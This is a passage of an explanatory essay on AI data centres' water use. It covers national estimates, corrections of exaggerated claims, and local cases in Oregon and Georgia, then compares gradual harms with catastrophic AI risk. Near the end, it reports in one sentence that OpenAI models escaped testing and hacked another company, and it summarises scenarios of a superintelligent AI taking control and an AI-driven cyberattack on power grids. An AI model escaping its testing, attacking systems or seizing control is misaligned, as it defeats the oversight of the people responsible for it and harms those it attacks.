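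Google's water figure covers only cooling at the data centre. By the formula, the electricity adds roughly 1.1 millilitres (0.24 watt-hours at 4.52 litres per kWh). That would bring the total to about 1.3 millilitres, five times the published figure but still far below the 2023 estimate. Google also left out training the model and generating images or video. Its figure is a median, so it doesn't show how much water unusually long requests use. An AI agent that worked for hours and consumed a whole kWh would need about 4,000 times the median prompt's electricity, and the water could come to several litres.

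Two other companies gave figures in mid-2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the average ChatGPT query used 0.000085 gallons, or about 0.32 millilitres. He gave no method, so readers can't tell what he included. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a response of about 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) from its Large 2 model. Its study covered the system's full life cycle, including hardware manufacturing, which helps explain why the result is over 100 times Google's. The differences between these companies' figures mostly reflect their accounting methods, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies by water efficiency.

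Text prompts also account for little of the industry's total. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Altman's per-prompt figure, answering them would take about 210,000 gallons a day, less than half of what the average site in Cooley and Shimabuku's data withdraws. The industry's total is much larger because it also includes training, images and video, other companies' AI, and computing unrelated to AI.

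### The American totals and where they come from

Recent reports repeat the same few numbers. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers*, for example, says American data centres directly consume 17 to 19 billion gallons of water a year, and that this will reach 60 to 110 billion by 2030. It also says that generating their electricity consumed 211 billion gallons in 2023.

The figures of 17 billion and 211 billion gallons both come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report. The laboratory estimated that data centres directly consumed 66 billion litres (17.4 billion gallons) of water in 2023, up from 21.2 billion litres in 2014, and indirectly consumed nearly 800 billion litres (211 billion gallons). It combined data on shipments of computer equipment with models of how much electricity and cooling the equipment needs. For indirect consumption, it assumed that each data centre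 used the same mix of power as the surrounding grid, leaving out contracts to buy wind or solar power and any on-site generators. Omitting on-site generators matters more now than it did in 2023, because many companies are planning their own gas plants.

The 19 billion gallon figure is harder to trace, but it fits newer electricity data. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the same laboratory's June 2026 update, estimates that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (192 billion kWh) in 2024, compared with the original estimate of 176 terawatt-hours for 2023. At the 2023 ratio of water to electricity, the 2024 total works out to 19 billion gallons. The update covers only electricity, so there is no new official water figure.

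Some reports that repeat the laboratory's figures get them wrong. Vance (2026), in *US data centers tripled water use to 17 billion gallons*, attributes more than 80% of the 17 billion gallons to power generation, but the laboratory's figure covers only direct use and excludes the water used by power stations. A report from the University of Colorado Boulder gives 32.8 billion gallons (124 billion litres) as a possible total for 2028, but this is the laboratory's upper estimate for only "hyperscale" data centres, the very large ones that companies such as Google and Amazon run.

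The laboratory's and the Water Foundation's estimates both include computing other than AI. Servers with AI chips used a little over 40 of the 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or about 23%. Cooling and other overheads used another 30% of the total. If AI servers accounted for a proportionate share of those overheads, AI's share of the total would be about a third. By that estimate, AI used roughly 50 to 75 billion gallons of water in 2023, including the water used to generate its electricity. This assumes that AI servers need as much water per kWh as other servers, and the estimate would be too low if they rely more on evaporation.

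### Projections for 2030

The Water Foundation's range of 60 to 110 billion gallons would mean that direct consumption at least triples in seven years. The numbers are similar to the laboratory's 2028 range for hyperscale data centres, 60 to 124 billion litres, but a gallon is almost four litres. If someone mistook litres for gallons, the projection is far too high.

Other evidence suggests that the projection of 60 to 110 billion gallons is plausible. Smith and colleagues expect data centres to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. At the 2023 ratio of water to electricity, that much electricity would take 64 billion gallons of cooling water, near the low end of the water projection. Reaching 110 billion would require about 0.64 litres per kWh, well above today's average but only about a third of the 1.8 that Cooley and Shimabuku give for AI data centres. The projection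 also fits reasonably well with Han and colleagues' peak, which would be four to five times the projected average of about 160 to 300 million gallons a day.

The forecast is much less certain when it includes the water used to generate electricity. If the grid's water intensity stayed at 4.52 litres per kWh, this indirect consumption would be about 775 billion gallons in 2030. It will probably be lower, because wind and solar power are replacing some thermal plants. In Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*, an Amazon spokesperson said the water intensity of American electricity had fallen by roughly 20% in a decade.

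Xiao and colleagues projected that AI alone would use 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres (193 to 297 billion gallons) of water a year by 2030, including the water used to generate its electricity, the Miami Herald reported. The lower figure is close to what all American data centres consumed in 2023.

### Is it 0.2% or 0.5% of American water?

The writer Andy Masley argues that AI is "barely using any water". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Data Centers* quotes him as saying that American data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons a day in 2023, out of national consumption of about 132 billion. That is a little under 0.2%.

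The Lawrence Berkeley figures give three different answers, depending on what the calculation includes.

| What the calculation includes | Million gallons a day | Share of 132 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use only | 48 | 0.04% |
| Masley's figure | 200 to 250 | 0.15% to 0.19% |
| Direct and indirect use | 626 | 0.47% |

Masley's figure is too high for cooling alone and too low for cooling plus the laboratory's full estimate of indirect use. Subtracting the 48 million gallons of direct use leaves 152 to 202 million gallons for electricity, or about 1.2 to 1.6 litres per kWh, compared with the laboratory's 4.52.

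Hydropower most likely explains the difference. The laboratory's indirect figure includes evaporation from reservoirs, which can be very large for each kWh a dam produces. But most reservoirs also store drinking water, irrigate farms or control floods, and researchers disagree about how much of the evaporation to assign to electricity. Leaving most of it out would lower the grid's water intensity to about Masley's figure.

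The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the world's data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used to generate their electricity, and projected that this would reach about 1,200 billion by 2030. The laboratory's total for the United States alone is 866 billion. US consumption can't exceed the world's, so the two organisations must be counting differently. The agency's figure works out at about 1.3 litres per kWh for cooling and electricity together, compared with 4.9 for the laboratory's.

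Neither 0.2% nor 0.5% is simply wrong. The 0.5% figure better matches the laboratory's published numbers, but it is a fair share only if the 132 billion gallons also includes evaporation from reservoirs. Otherwise, the calculation counts that water for data centres but not for other users. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, puts direct and indirect use together at less than 1% of American consumption. Masley is also right that most of this computing wasn't for AI in 2023, though AI's share is growing.

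### The seven-state claim

A much larger number began to circulate in August 2026. In September, the technology site TechRadar published *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026), which reported that data centres in seven states use more water than all the cities in California. According to its summary line, they "consume 10.4 million acre-feet of water". An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, so this is 3.4 trillion gallons a year, or 15 times the national total from Lawrence Berkeley, even though the seven states have only about half the country's data centres.

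The number comes from *Water Behind the Watts*, which the sustainability nonprofit Ceres published on 25 August. The states are Virginia, Texas, California, Illinois, Georgia, Ohio and Arizona. The 3.4 trillion gallons are for generating electricity, not for cooling. The comparison with California's cities came from a Bloomberg Law story, which Aquafornia listed the same day under *Data centers use more water than California cities, study says* (2026). Californian cities use about 8 million acre-feet (2.6 trillion gallons) a year.

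Ceres estimated water withdrawals, as Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* makes clear, so "consume" is the wrong word. Many older power stations pump river water through the plant once to cool the steam and return nearly all of it. All of this water counts as withdrawal, but only the small part that evaporates counts as consumption.

Hydropower inflates the total further. California accounts for almost 1.4 trillion of the 3.4 trillion gallons because it relies on dams more than the other states do. Most of that must be water that flows through turbines and continues down the river. ESG Dive attributes California's high figure to evaporation from reservoirs, but the figure is six times the laboratory's estimate for every data centre in the country, which already includes reservoir evaporation. Mark (2026), who reposted a summary of the TechRadar story, includes the caveat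 about hydropower and says the figure "might be a bit overstated", which is too mild if readers take the figure as consumption. The same gallon could turn a turbine in the mountains and later come out of a tap in Los Angeles, and the comparison with California's cities would count it on both sides.

By a rough calculation, Ceres' figure works out at about 134 litres withdrawn per kWh if data centres in the seven states used half of the 192 terawatt-hours in 2024. The laboratory's consumption figure is 4.52 litres per kWh, or about 3% of that. The two estimates are therefore compatible if power stations and dams return about 97% of the water. On the laboratory's figures, data centres in these states would consume around 0.35 million acre-feet a year, including cooling, compared with the 10.4 million withdrawn in Ceres' estimate.

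Ceres' estimate has weaknesses even as a measure of withdrawals. Latitude Media reports that only 194 of the more than 1,400 power plants in the study reported their water use, so Ceres used standard factors for the rest. Ceres also assigned water to data centres according to their share of each state's electricity, although power crosses state lines. Kirsten James, who directs Ceres' water programme, said the study showed the scale of the issue "at least directionally" but was not a precise science.

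Withdrawals do matter, because a power station that can't take enough water from a river during a drought may have to reduce its output, and the warm water it returns can harm fish. Ceres found that 66% of the water-using plants in these states were in areas of medium-high to extremely high water stress, where demand takes a large share of the available supply. This finding helps in judging whether the electricity supply is vulnerable, but it isn't evidence that data centres use up more water than California's cities.

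The table puts the main annual totals into the same unit.

| Source | What it measures | Billion gallons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2023 | Direct consumption, United States | 17.4 |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2023 | Indirect consumption, United States | 211 |
| Masley, 2023 | Consumption, probably without most reservoir evaporation | 73 to 91 |
| International Energy Agency, 2025 | Direct and indirect consumption, world | 148 |
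| Water Foundation, 2030 | Direct consumption, United States | 60 to 110 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2030 | Direct and indirect consumption, AI in the United States | 193 to 297 |
| Ceres, 2024 | Withdrawals for electricity, seven states | 3,400 |

### What companies don't disclose

Jonathan Koomey, who has studied data centres' energy and water use, told Trellis that companies face "numbers that are all over the place" and have no clear standards for measuring water. The federal government doesn't systematically track the industry's water consumption. According to Vance, some agreements with cities restrict what officials can reveal about a data centre's water use and the price it pays.

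Large technology companies publish annual water figures, but they choose what to include. Latitude Media found that Meta was the only one of the four biggest operators to report the water used to generate its electricity, which in 2024 was more than 20 times its direct consumption. Amazon says it tracks this water but hasn't published the amount because the industry has no common standard. Google says it reports only direct use because that is what it can control. Microsoft did not say whether it tracks the water used to generate its electricity.

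Even the direct figures leave a lot out. Cooley and Shimabuku couldn't tell whether some of their 65 "facilities" were single buildings or whole campuses, and companies didn't consistently say which cooling system they used. The 65 sites consumed about 8 billion gallons a year, nearly half of the 17 billion gallons the laboratory estimated for the whole United States in 2023. Some of the sites are in other countries, but the comparison suggests that American consumption may already be well above that estimate.

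Companies also rarely separate AI from their other computing, or training from everyday use, so outsiders have to infer AI's share from chip sales. Peak daily demand is seldom public either. California passed two laws in 2026 that will require developers to tell the state more about potential and actual water use (Kiparsky, 2026, *Next steps towards clarity on data center water use*). In most other places, a town considering a new data centre may know how much water the centre is expected to use in a year, but not how much it would need on the hottest day of the year.

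## Is the amount too small to count as a serious AI risk?

AI's water use is too small to cause a national water shortage in the United States, and chatting with an AI adds almost nothing to one person's water use. But AI's water use could still seriously harm a particular town. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used nearly 40% of the city's water in 2025. In Hillsboro, also in Oregon, about 14 data centres used less than 2% of the city's water.

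### Masley's argument

Andy Masley makes the best-known case for dismissing the worry in *The AI water issue is fake*. He assumes that AI accounts for 20% of data centres' water use, which makes it about 0.04% of American water consumption. If we count only the water used for cooling, AI's share falls to 0.008%, or 10.6 million gallons a day, about eight times what the utility in his home town of 16,000 people supplies. AI's share of data-centre use was probably closer to a quarter to a third, but the national percentage would still be tiny after correcting for this.

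Masley sees data centres as ordinary industrial water users at the local level. His main example is Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix and uses 777 billion gallons of water a year. He cites an estimate that all of Arizona's data centres used 905 million gallons in 2025, which equals 0.12% of the county's total. The county's golf courses use 29 billion. He also calculates that data centres there generate about 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon as golf courses.

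Masley repeated the case in July 2026 on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment (Bateman and Masley, *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*). He recommended thinking like a city planner, who would learn little from being told that a project needs two million gallons a day. The planner would learn more from being told that it would take 2% of the region's water, or about as much as a nearby factory. He accepted that data centres use a very large share of the water in a few places, and that some data centres have harmed their neighbours through noise and air pollution.

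The AI industry has adopted similar comparisons. Undark (2025) reported that the leaders of a new industry group described data centres' water use as "less than America's golf courses". Masley denies that the industry pays him for his opinions.

### How many prompts make a pair of jeans?

According to Masley's essay, making a pair of jeans takes as much water as 5.4 million chatbot prompts. He assumes 2 millilitres per prompt, including the water used to generate electricity, so the jeans would take 10,800 litres. On the podcast he said "a million" prompts, which would be 2,000 litres at the same rate. The table uses the 10,800-litre figure for jeans, with other assumptions about AI.

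| Type of AI use | Water each time | Uses per pair of jeans | Time to use that much water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, Masley's figure | 2 ml | 5.4 million | About 300 years at 50 a day |
| Mistral's 400-token response, including hardware | 45 ml | 240,000 | 13 years at 50 a day |
| Agent task using 1 kWh, at average American water intensity | 4.9 litres | 2,200 | 6 years at one a day |

The comparison holds up well for someone who types questions into a chatbot. A commenter on Masley's essay objected to a similar comparison with chicken, noting that the chicken's figure covered every stage of production, while the AI figure covered only the use of the finished system. The jeans comparison holds up against this objection too, because Mistral's estimate includes making the hardware and it still takes 13 years of heavy use to match the jeans.

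In *Oh I'm using more energy*, a reply to an earlier post by Masley, Belshaw objects that such comparisons ignore frequency, because people may prompt an AI far more often than they do the other things on Masley's charts. This makes little difference for one person's chatbot use. Fifty prompts a day would use 100 millilitres of water, while Masley puts the average American's total water footprint, including food and manufactured goods, at about 1,600 litres a day. The objection is stronger for AI agents, since a person whose agents used 10 kWh a day would add about 49 litres, or 3%, to that footprint.

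Frequency matters much more when the comparison covers a whole country. The water that American data centres consumed in 2023, directly and indirectly, would make about 80 million pairs of jeans at 10,800 litres each. AI's share would make perhaps 20 to 27 million. Masley answers that hundreds of millions of people share the benefits of that water. But the burden is less widely shared, because the water comes from particular rivers and aquifers. A person who doesn't buy a pair of jeans saves water where the cotton grows, which may be thousands of miles from the town whose water cools the data centre.

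### The book that was wrong by a factor of a thousand

The journalist Karen Hao's bestselling book *Empire of AI* said that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, would use about a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, challenged the figure, and Hao replied with the text of the government document she had relied on. The document labelled the residential water use figures as litres, but they were in cubic metres (1,000 litres each).

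A simple check would have exposed the problem. If the document's total were in litres, each resident would have only about 0.16 litres a day for drinking, cooking and washing. The total makes sense in cubic metres, because it then comes to about 159 litres per resident a day, which is normal for household use.

Hao (2025) published a correction in December 2025, thanked Masley and took responsibility for not checking the numbers. According to Google's environmental report, the data centre could use 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. The residents of Cerrillos used 5.10 billion litres in 2019, so the data centre could use 1.045 times as much water as they did, not a thousand times as much. Hao revised the text to say that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos", and also changed a projection of AI's worldwide water use that had described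 withdrawals as consumption.

Hao and Masley still disagree about the 169 litres, which is the most that Google could have drawn at any moment. Masley thinks actual use would have been 10% to 20% of the city's. Hao kept the maximum because experts disagree on how much to reduce it, and because companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for instance, asked a Spanish region to raise the limit for three data centres by 48%. The maximum is a poor forecast of annual use, but it is the right number for deciding whether the pipes could supply enough water on the hottest day.

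A British campaign made a similar mistake in 2026 when it claimed that one planned data centre would account for 8% of the East of England's expected water shortfall in 2050 (Dumitriu, 2026, *Will data centres drink us dry?*). The campaigners estimated that the data centre would use up to 250 million litres a year, or about 0.7 million litres a day. The expected shortfall is 800 million litres a day, so the correct share is less than 0.1%.

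These errors are good evidence that some popular claims are wildly exaggerated. They don't show that the actual water use is harmless, since a data centre that could use as much water as 88,000 people would still be a very large customer.

### Where companies build data centres

Data centres' percentage of national water consumption depends heavily on which total is used. Masley compares data centres with all American water consumption, most of which goes to farming and industry. Data centres usually get their cooling water from public systems, which supply about 40 billion gallons a day. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* reports that customers of these systems consume only about 12% of what they take, or roughly 4.8 billion gallons a day. Data centres' direct consumption in 2023 was about 1% of this smaller total, compared with 0.04% of all American consumption.

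Even 1% is an average over about 50,000 community water systems, and one town's surplus rarely helps another because moving water long distances is expensive. Masley notes that freshwater sources regularly refill, but a reader objected that many American aquifers are losing water faster than nature replaces it. In those places, even a modest new user adds to the deficit.

People often say that two-thirds of American data centres built since 2022 are in water-stressed areas. The figure comes from a May 2025 Bloomberg News analysis, *AI is draining water from areas that need it most*, by Leonardo Nicoletti, Michelle Ma and Dina Bass. It also includes data centres still in development, since a wire report, Central Chronicle's *US data centers drain water from areas that need it most*, describes them as "built or in development" since 2022. Five states accounted for 72% of the new data centres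 in high-stress areas.

Some retellings have changed the claim. TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Boom is Draining Water From Drought-Prone Areas* (2025) leaves out the words "in development". In an interview that Masley quotes, Hao described the analysis as covering data centres around the world.

A newer statistic sounds similar but measures drought instead of water stress. Tom's Hardware's *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* reports a Guardian analysis of 809 planned American data centres, which found 517 of them, or 64%, on land that had been in drought during the previous year. Drought is a temporary lack of water, while water stress compares demand with the renewable supply. A wet region can have a drought, and a desert city with reliable canals can be under high water stress for decades without running out.

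Masley objects that Bloomberg's map marks each data centre with a dot, however little water it uses. The criticism is fair because a site with closed-loop cooling counts as much as one that evaporates a million gallons a day. The share of new data centres in water-stressed areas also needs a baseline. If two-thirds of all new factories and homes were in those areas too, data centres wouldn't be unusual, although their water use could still do harm there.

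Figures based on volume are more useful. According to SourceMaterial's *Big Tech’s data centre push will take water*, Microsoft said that 42% of its water in 2023 came from areas with water stress. Google said that 15% of its consumption was in areas of high water scarcity. The companies used different definitions, so the figures don't show that Microsoft's water use was riskier, but both took substantial amounts from places with little water to spare.

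### When the pipes are too small

A town can have enough water for the year but be unable to deliver it on a hot afternoon because its treatment plant, pumps or pipes are too small for the peak, as *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) explains. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* describes a data centre in Wisconsin that expects to use an average of only 23,000 gallons a day but asked for a peak supply of 700,000. That peak would come when residents also want more water, even though the data centre's annual use, about 8 million gallons, seems trivial.

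Many utilities don't have that much spare capacity. A 100-megawatt data centre with evaporative cooling typically needs a peak supply of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. In the most recent national survey, from 2006, water systems serving between 10,001 and 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day to spare. The survey is old, but utilities usually add capacity only as their populations grow, so many probably still lack the capacity for a data centre this size.

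Newton County, Georgia, is the only place where Masley has found that running a data centre helped raise household water bills. He estimates that Meta's data centre uses only about 2% of the county's water, but the county's budget documents list a second Meta campus among the reasons for bringing forward expensive upgrades, along with inflation and uncertainty about housing. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* cites a projected 33% rise in rates over two years, when the usual increase is about 2% a year. Another developer asked the county for 6 million gallons a day in 2025, and a water authority representative said "we just don't have the water".

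Newton County also became known for residents' wells drying up after construction began on Meta's site. News outlets ran headlines blaming data centres for "guzzling" water, but Masley points out that the data centre wasn't yet running and was never going to use local groundwater. He attributes the damage to sediment from the building work. If he is right, the harm to residents was real but isn't evidence about how much water cooling uses.

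Masley replies that where pipes are too small, a big customer can pay for bigger ones. Large water systems usually supply each gallon more cheaply than small ones, so in a place with plenty of raw water, a data centre could lower other people's costs. For example, one company agreed to spend $25 million on water and sewer improvements in Leesburg, Virginia, in return for about 0.64 million gallons a day.

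Money doesn't solve the problem quickly, though. A data centre in Indiana may have to wait until 2031 for its full supply of 8 million gallons a day, and finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years. Companies' payments protect residents only if the contract covers the whole cost of the upgrade.

The lack of visible shortages is weaker evidence than it seems, because utilities can refuse large requests. Many data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, use dry cooling, partly because the water system might not have had enough capacity for them. If all of them had used evaporative cooling, their demand could have exceeded the available supply on the hottest days. The county avoided a shortage, but dry cooling uses more electricity, especially in summer. Masley is right that residents still have water, partly because someone planned for the limited supply.

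### Two cities in Oregon

The Dalles, a city of about 16,200 people, has had Google data centres since 2006. *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026) reports that Google's share of the city's water rose from 12% in 2012 to a third in 2024. *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (OregonLive, 2026) gives the latest figures.

| Year | Google's water use in The Dalles, gallons | Share of the city's water |
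|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 million | 12% |
| 2024 | 434 million | About 33% |
| 2025 | Nearly 550 million | Nearly 40% |

In 2025, Google used about 93 gallons of water a day per resident. Its use has grown more than fivefold since 2012, while the population grew by about 12% between 2012 and Ehrlich's report.

The city wants to acquire 150 acres of national forest to enlarge its reservoir from 900 to about 3,000 acre-feet, at a cost of around $70 million. Much of the water would come from the Dog River, which has run dry before. Threatened salmon and steelhead rely on cold water from the river system it feeds, and environmental groups fear the city will divert too much of the Dog River's water.

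City officials deny that the expansion is for Google. Ehrlich (2026) confirms in *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate* that the city has had a plan for a larger reservoir since 1991. But in 2020, city staff told the US Forest Service that the existing reservoir would be enough for at least another ten years. Google announced two more data centres the following year. The city's 2024 plan allows for an unnamed industrial user that needs about a million gallons a day, and a retired public works director says this isn't Google. The evidence supports the view that Google is one cause of the pressure on supply, but doesn't establish how much smaller the expansion would be without Google.

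Residents will pay for some of the work. The city expects to spend about $260 million on its water system over 20 years, and Google's taxes and other payments should cover almost a quarter of that. Ehrlich first reported that household rates would rise by 7% by 2036, then corrected the figure to 99%. That increase pays for the whole system, so not all of it can be attributed to data centres.

Google has also brought benefits. It agreed to provide $28.5 million of water infrastructure and transferred some groundwater rights to the city. Columbia Gorge News reported that Google later handed over a system for storing water in the aquifer. Ehrlich's reporting doesn't describe any households losing their water supply because of Google.

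Google bought the site of a former aluminium smelter, which had the right to pump up to 3.88 million gallons a day, far more than the roughly 1.5 million Google used daily in 2025. This supports Masley's view that data centres aren't unique in how much water they use. But the smelter's pumping had strained the aquifer, and groundwater levels began to recover only after it closed, which shows that an ordinary industrial user can still do serious damage.

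Residents' concerns about data centres led the City of Hillsboro to publish *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (2026), which estimates that about 14 sites used 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76% of the city's 6.3 billion. That is about a fifth of what Google used in The Dalles. One solar-panel factory, now closed, used 150 million gallons a year.

Hillsboro can also meet its peak demand. It can treat 41.7 million gallons a day and needs about 30 million on its busiest day, which leaves about 11.7 million spare. The data centres use about 300,000 gallons a day on average. Even at 30 times that on the hottest day, they would need about 9 million gallons, less than the spare capacity. Most of them have closed-loop cooling, so their actual peak is probably much lower.

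The City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers Fact Sheet* explains that the city's estimate leaves out any data centres in the part of the city served by another water district. The estimate also excludes the water used to generate data centres' electricity. Neither omission suggests that Hillsboro's own system is close to a shortage.

### Is it hypocritical to object?

Masley's comparisons can make critics of AI look like hypocrites, since they also wear jeans and read books. In *AI and the Water Wasting Machine*, Boyd (2026) responds with a thought experiment about the Water Waster 3000, a machine that uses drinking water to spin a wheel connected to nothing. Some people enjoy watching it. Pointing out that farms use far more water would be a weak defence of the machine, because it wastes whatever it uses.

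People who think AI has little value can object to its water use for that reason. Boyd admits that these critics may also waste water on clothes they don't need, but argues that someone who buys jeans can still criticise a running tap. Calling them hypocrites assumes that AI is worth the water it uses, which they dispute.

This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't make the harm larger. Masley compares cutting AI's water use to saving one cent on something useless while spending $40,000 on something fun. A person trying to save money should look at the $40,000 first. Boyd can consistently call the water wasted and agree that it ranks low among environmental problems. But a town can't use Masley's argument to decide whether a data centre is a good use of its last spare million gallons.

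Sameer Shah, who teaches a university course on sustainability, thinks the debate over quantities misses what many opponents care about. In *Improving “water efficiency” of data centres is a red herring* (Water Alternatives, October 2026), he argues that more efficient cooling may not reduce opposition to data centres. Communities often use arguments about water to resist wider changes, and people also worry about inequality, dependence on AI and cyberattacks. Shah warns that efficiency could even be used to justify building data centres faster.

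Shah is probably right that a closed loop won't satisfy someone whose real objection is to AI itself. But he offers no data on whether opposition falls when a developer promises to use less water, and some people object mainly because they fear for their wells, so efficiency does matter to them. Masley, arguing from the other side, makes the related complaint that people disguise a moral judgment about AI as a factual claim about the environment. If a town's main objection is that AI will concentrate wealth, neither a cut in water use nor a higher estimate of it would settle the dispute.

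## Can a gradual or local harm rank with a sudden catastrophe?

A gradual harm can rank with a sudden catastrophe if it is large and certain enough. By 2028, air pollution from powering American data centres could cause about 1,000 deaths a year. Ten years at that rate would mean 10,000 deaths, which equals the expected deaths from a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people. Water use is much harder to rank this high, because it does less damage and people have many ways to limit it.

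### A certain loss and a 1% chance of disaster

Suppose a government has to rank a guaranteed loss of $1.7 billion against a one-off 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The $1.7 billion is the cost of replacing all the water that American data centres consumed in 2023, at $2 per cubic metre. This figure overstates the harm, since some of the water came from places where water is plentiful. The disaster's expected harm is 1% of a million deaths, or 10,000.

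Comparing dollars with deaths requires a price for the risk of dying. American regulators use the "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Masley's *A crash course on US air pollution* puts it at about $12 million today. At that value, the 10,000 expected deaths come to $120 billion, about 70 times the certain loss.

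| Chance of the disaster | Expected deaths | Expected cost | Compared with a certain $1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | $120 billion | 70 times as large |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $12 billion | 7 times as large |
| 0.014% (1 in 7,000) | 140 | $1.7 billion | Equal |
| 0.001% | 10 | $120 million | A fourteenth |

The ranking reverses at a probability of about 1 in 7,000, and informed people disagree enough about AI for that to matter. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 as low as 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, which is below that point. But one tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths, and a 0.01% chance of that many deaths still means 80,000 expected deaths. A low probability moves a risk down the ranking only if its severity stays the same.

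The ranking can also change if losses to poorer people count for more. A $10,000 bill for a new well hurts a poor household more than a rich one, so some economists multiply each loss by a weight. In a simple version, the weight is the average income divided by the victim's income, so the bill counts as $20,000 for a household on half the average. The weighted water loss would match $120 billion only if the victims lived on about a seventieth of the average income, far less than people in any American community live on. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, a seventh would be enough, and income gaps that large are common between rich and poor countries.

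Weights of this kind raise the value placed on financial losses more than the value placed on deaths, because analysts usually value every death equally already. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026), for example, applied one value to people of all ages and incomes.

Permanence makes a bigger difference. If pumping damaged aquifers so badly that the $1.7 billion loss recurred every year forever, the total would be worth $85 billion today, discounting future losses by 2% a year, which is close to the $120 billion. But very little of the actual loss is permanent, because most of it ends when a data centre closes or changes its cooling.

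A disaster can also have permanent effects. If one in every thousand disasters of this size led to human extinction, that would add 80,000 expected deaths (1% × 0.1% × 8 billion people), even without counting future generations. Anyone who gives extra weight to irreversible harm has to do so for both harms being compared, and this usually raises the severity of the disaster more.

### Why speculative risks stay near the top

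People know some of these probabilities much better than others. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that people tend to stay most worried about the risks that are hardest to analyse. When people first hear about one of the more plausible threats to human survival, they might reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a major one. If they could then study it properly, there is about a 90% chance that they would become less worried. If they can't, their estimate stays at about 10%.

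Garfinkel explains this with two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of always paying out and a 90% chance of never paying out. The first has a model number, so a player can call the manufacturer and will most likely learn that it never pays. The second has no markings. If the player learns that the first never pays, they should prefer the second, although nobody has learned anything good about it.

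Garfinkel's historical example is overpopulation, which many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s expected to cause a global disaster. Someone new to the subject could reasonably have given it a 10% chance of being a major risk, but later evidence showed that it wasn't one. Climate change is also relatively easy to study, because researchers have records of past temperatures and tested models. But when he wrote, the case for danger from misaligned AI rested mostly on abstract arguments, analogies and the behaviour of much simpler systems.

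Sceptics can use this argument to say that AI catastrophe ranks above water use partly because nobody can measure it. Garfinkel accepts that ignorance may explain much of the concern about misaligned AI, but he doesn't think the concern is irrational. Better information could also show that the danger is much greater than people thought. Until people can rule that out, they have reason to give the risk more attention, even if they will probably look over-worried in hindsight.

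One commenter objected that 10% is too high a starting point. If 99 of every 100 such scares turned out to have a 1% probability and the other turned out to be certain, the right starting point would be about 2% (0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%). Garfinkel replied that he meant only the few most plausible risks. Another commenter thought that 50% might be reasonable for any technology more powerful than humans. When a risk is hard to study, evidence can move people only a limited distance from these starting points, which helps explain why estimates for AI vary so much.

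The evidence about AI has improved since then. OpenAI's models have escaped testing and hacked another company, so researchers can rely less on analogies. That evidence has not made the risk look smaller, but the 90% figure allows for such exceptions.

Better figures on water use have made a national shortage look very unlikely, but they have also raised concern about local shortages by showing how much water The Dalles, Oregon, supplies to Google. Where companies keep their peak demand secret, Garfinkel's reasoning supports staying worried until someone publishes the figures.

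### Decisive and accumulative risk

Expected-harm calculations usually treat each risk separately, so they may miss the danger of several harms combining. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, such as a superintelligent AI taking control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

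Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, AI has flooded public debate with fake material, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of earlier jobs, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

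Each problem makes the others harder to solve, so their combined harm can be much greater than the sum of the separate harms. People might wait out a long blackout if they trust their government, but after years of seeing convincing fakes, they may not believe instructions about where to find food.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers this objection by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

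The scenario also depends heavily on its trigger. A successful attack on the power grids of three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the disaster comes from the earlier damage. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate a probability and calls for simulations to test the idea. The paper makes a strong case that small harms can interact, but a weaker case that they could end civilisation.

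### Could water use be a link in the chain?

Kasirzadeh lists environmental harm among AI's social risks, with the energy used in training as an example, but leaves it out of the MISTER scenario. Water use could still contribute to an accumulative catastrophe if four things happened:

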